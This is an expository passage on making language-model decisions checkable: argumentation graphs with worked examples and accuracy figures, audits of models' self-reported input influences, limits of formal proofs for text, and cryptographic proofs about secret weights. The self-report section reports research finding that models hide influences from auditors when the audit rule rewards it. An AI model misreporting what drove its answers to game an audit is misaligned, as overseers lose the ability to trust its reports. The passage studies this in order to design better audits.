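A language model can also write the arguments in a QBAF, and the graph then determines the decision. ArgLLMs, a 2025 method, used existing language models in this way to judge whether claims are true. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains the models for the task and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict.

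The language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a second model gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. The claim itself starts at 0.5. A published formula, DF-QuAD, then computes its final strength:

- Supporters with strengths s₁, s₂, … have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and attackers combine in the same way.
- If the supporters are stronger by d, the claim rises by d times its distance from 1. If the attackers are stronger by d, it falls by d times its distance from 0.

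Suppose a claim has two supporters, scored 0.8 and 0.5, and an attacker scored 0.6. The supporters combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which exceeds the attacker's 0.6 by 0.3, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The system answers "true" at 2/3 or above and "false" at 1/3 or below, so this claim is uncertain. If the scoring model had given the second supporter 0.7 instead of 0.5, the claim would have reached 0.67 and the system would have answered "true".

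Freedman and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 750 claims adapted from existing datasets and 1,746 real-world claims. Guessing would score about 33% on either set.

| Method | Adapted claims | Real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on correct answers | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, all with starting strength 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
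| Arguments scored by the untrained model | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments scored by a trained model | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Training the scoring model made the argument graph about as accurate as a direct answer. The 1.8-point lead on the adapted claims is about the size of the sampling error. The uncertain claims in that set also came from a different dataset than the true and false ones, so a model might recognise some of them by their style.

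The graph's verdict is guaranteed to follow from the arguments and their strengths, and anyone can check this with a calculator. The guarantee doesn't show that the arguments are true, and Freedman and colleagues leave connecting them to outside evidence for future work. When they trained the model that writes the arguments, they rewarded it for arguments that led the graph to the right verdict, so a false argument that helped would also have earned a reward.

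The formula can also count the same argument more than once. Ten paraphrases of one weak argument, each with strength 0.2, combine to 0.89. They would raise a claim with no attackers from 0.5 to 0.95.

The graph also doesn't show how the language model arrived at the arguments or their strengths. The model may have been biased towards one verdict from the start and generated arguments to match, and the graph would look the same.

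*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a method that reduces the language model's role in each decision. The model reads a set of guidelines once and builds a general argument graph for each option, with a formal condition on each argument. For a new case, the model only extracts a list of facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions those facts don't meet. If a user corrects an argument, the correction also applies to later cases.

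The researchers tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using 360 patient descriptions and nine treatments. The best version matched 88.2% of the expected recommendations, compared with 87.8% for the better of two language models that answered directly. But the worst of the 16 versions matched only 44.3%. The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label, and 0.5 is the score at which ArgEval's best versions start each treatment.

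ArgEval's general graphs would allow proofs about future cases, unlike the graphs that ArgLLMs produces for each claim. Once the facts are fixed, the recommendation depends only on the graph, so a program could check a rule such as "a patient's sex never changes the recommendation" for every combination of facts. The proof would start from the extracted facts, so it wouldn't cover mistakes the language model makes when extracting them from the patient's description.

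### Reasoning text and self-reports

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can easily take this text for an explanation. Dejl and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Chen and others, which found that the text can omit factors that affected the answer. Checking that each step follows from the one before doesn't show that the steps produced the answer.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of self-report that outsiders can test. A model answers a question and then states, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor replaces one part at a time and records how often the answer changes. In one example, the model chooses between two job candidates. Replacing the preferred candidate's race and gender does not change the answer,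 but removing the punctuality requirement reverses it.

Auditors can rarely test every part of an input. Zhang and colleagues prove that if auditors concentrate on the parts a model reports as important, a model scored on its reports can score better by hiding influences. Suppose changing one part of the input reverses the answer half the time. An auditor who tries three replacements will see 0, 1, 2 or 3 reversals, so even a truthful report of 0.5 never matches the observed fraction, and its average squared error is 0.083. If the model reports no influence, the auditor doesn't check that part and the report incurs no penalty. Selecting some audits without regard to the report removes this advantage.

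The researchers tested the theory on five commercial models. With the scoring rules stated explicitly, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully when the audit rule changed. The experiment shows that models can respond to such incentives, but not that they hide influences in ordinary use.

Even a perfect audit of this kind can miss influences that overlap. If either of two facts in a passage is enough to produce the answer, removing just one doesn't change it, so the audit gives both an influence of 0.

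### Text, honesty and secret weights

A proof needs a domain, the set of inputs it covers, and this is hard to define for ordinary text. With images, verifiers can let each pixel vary by a small amount. Text has no equivalent small change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a full paraphrase preserves it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the domain is every text up to some length, a verifier that can only run the model must try them all in the worst case.

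Fixed templates avoid this difficulty. There are only 90,000 addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 299, so a computer can run a model on every one. This would show whether a given rule holds for the model's answers to those prompts, but not whether it holds for the same problems phrased as questions.

The property to prove can be as hard to define as the domain. The method of Gross and colleagues works with any measure of performance that has a formal definition. Accuracy at finding the largest number is easy to define, but honesty is harder because a model is dishonest if it states something it believes to be false, so a formal definition would have to identify the model's beliefs in its internal numbers. We could instead prove that its answers match a list of correct ones, but this wouldn't prove honesty, because a model can be mistaken without being dishonest and can answer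 correctly while believing its answer is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, says that methods for studying these workings can help to verify and control behaviour but don't directly address how to specify what we want. It also lists as an open question how confident we can be in an explanation when several different ones fit the same behaviour.

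Size is another obstacle. The largest image classifier on which De Palma and colleagues proved explanations has 17 million parameters, and a language model with seven billion is about 400 times as large. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear like a ReLU network. And a language model runs once for each token it writes, adding that token to the next input, so a proof about a 500-token answer has to cover 500 runs.

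Finally, the companies behind many of the most capable models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't check a certificate that refers to them.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which a provider commits to a set of weights without revealing them, then proves that a particular answer came from those weights. The paper covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. The proof shows which computation ran but does not explain it. However, if a trusted auditor had already proved that an explanation holds for the committed model, users could confirm that the same model produced their answers.

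Proving every step is slow, so the provider can prove a random sample instead. For a short prompt on TinyLlama, the full proof divides the calculation into 47 chunks and takes about 21 minutes, not counting the time to prepare the weights. Proving the two fixed chunks and a random five of the other 45 takes less than five minutes. If the provider tampered with one of those 45, the sample would include it 11% of the time. If the provider did this in every answer, an auditor who checked 40 answers would have a 99% chance of detecting it.
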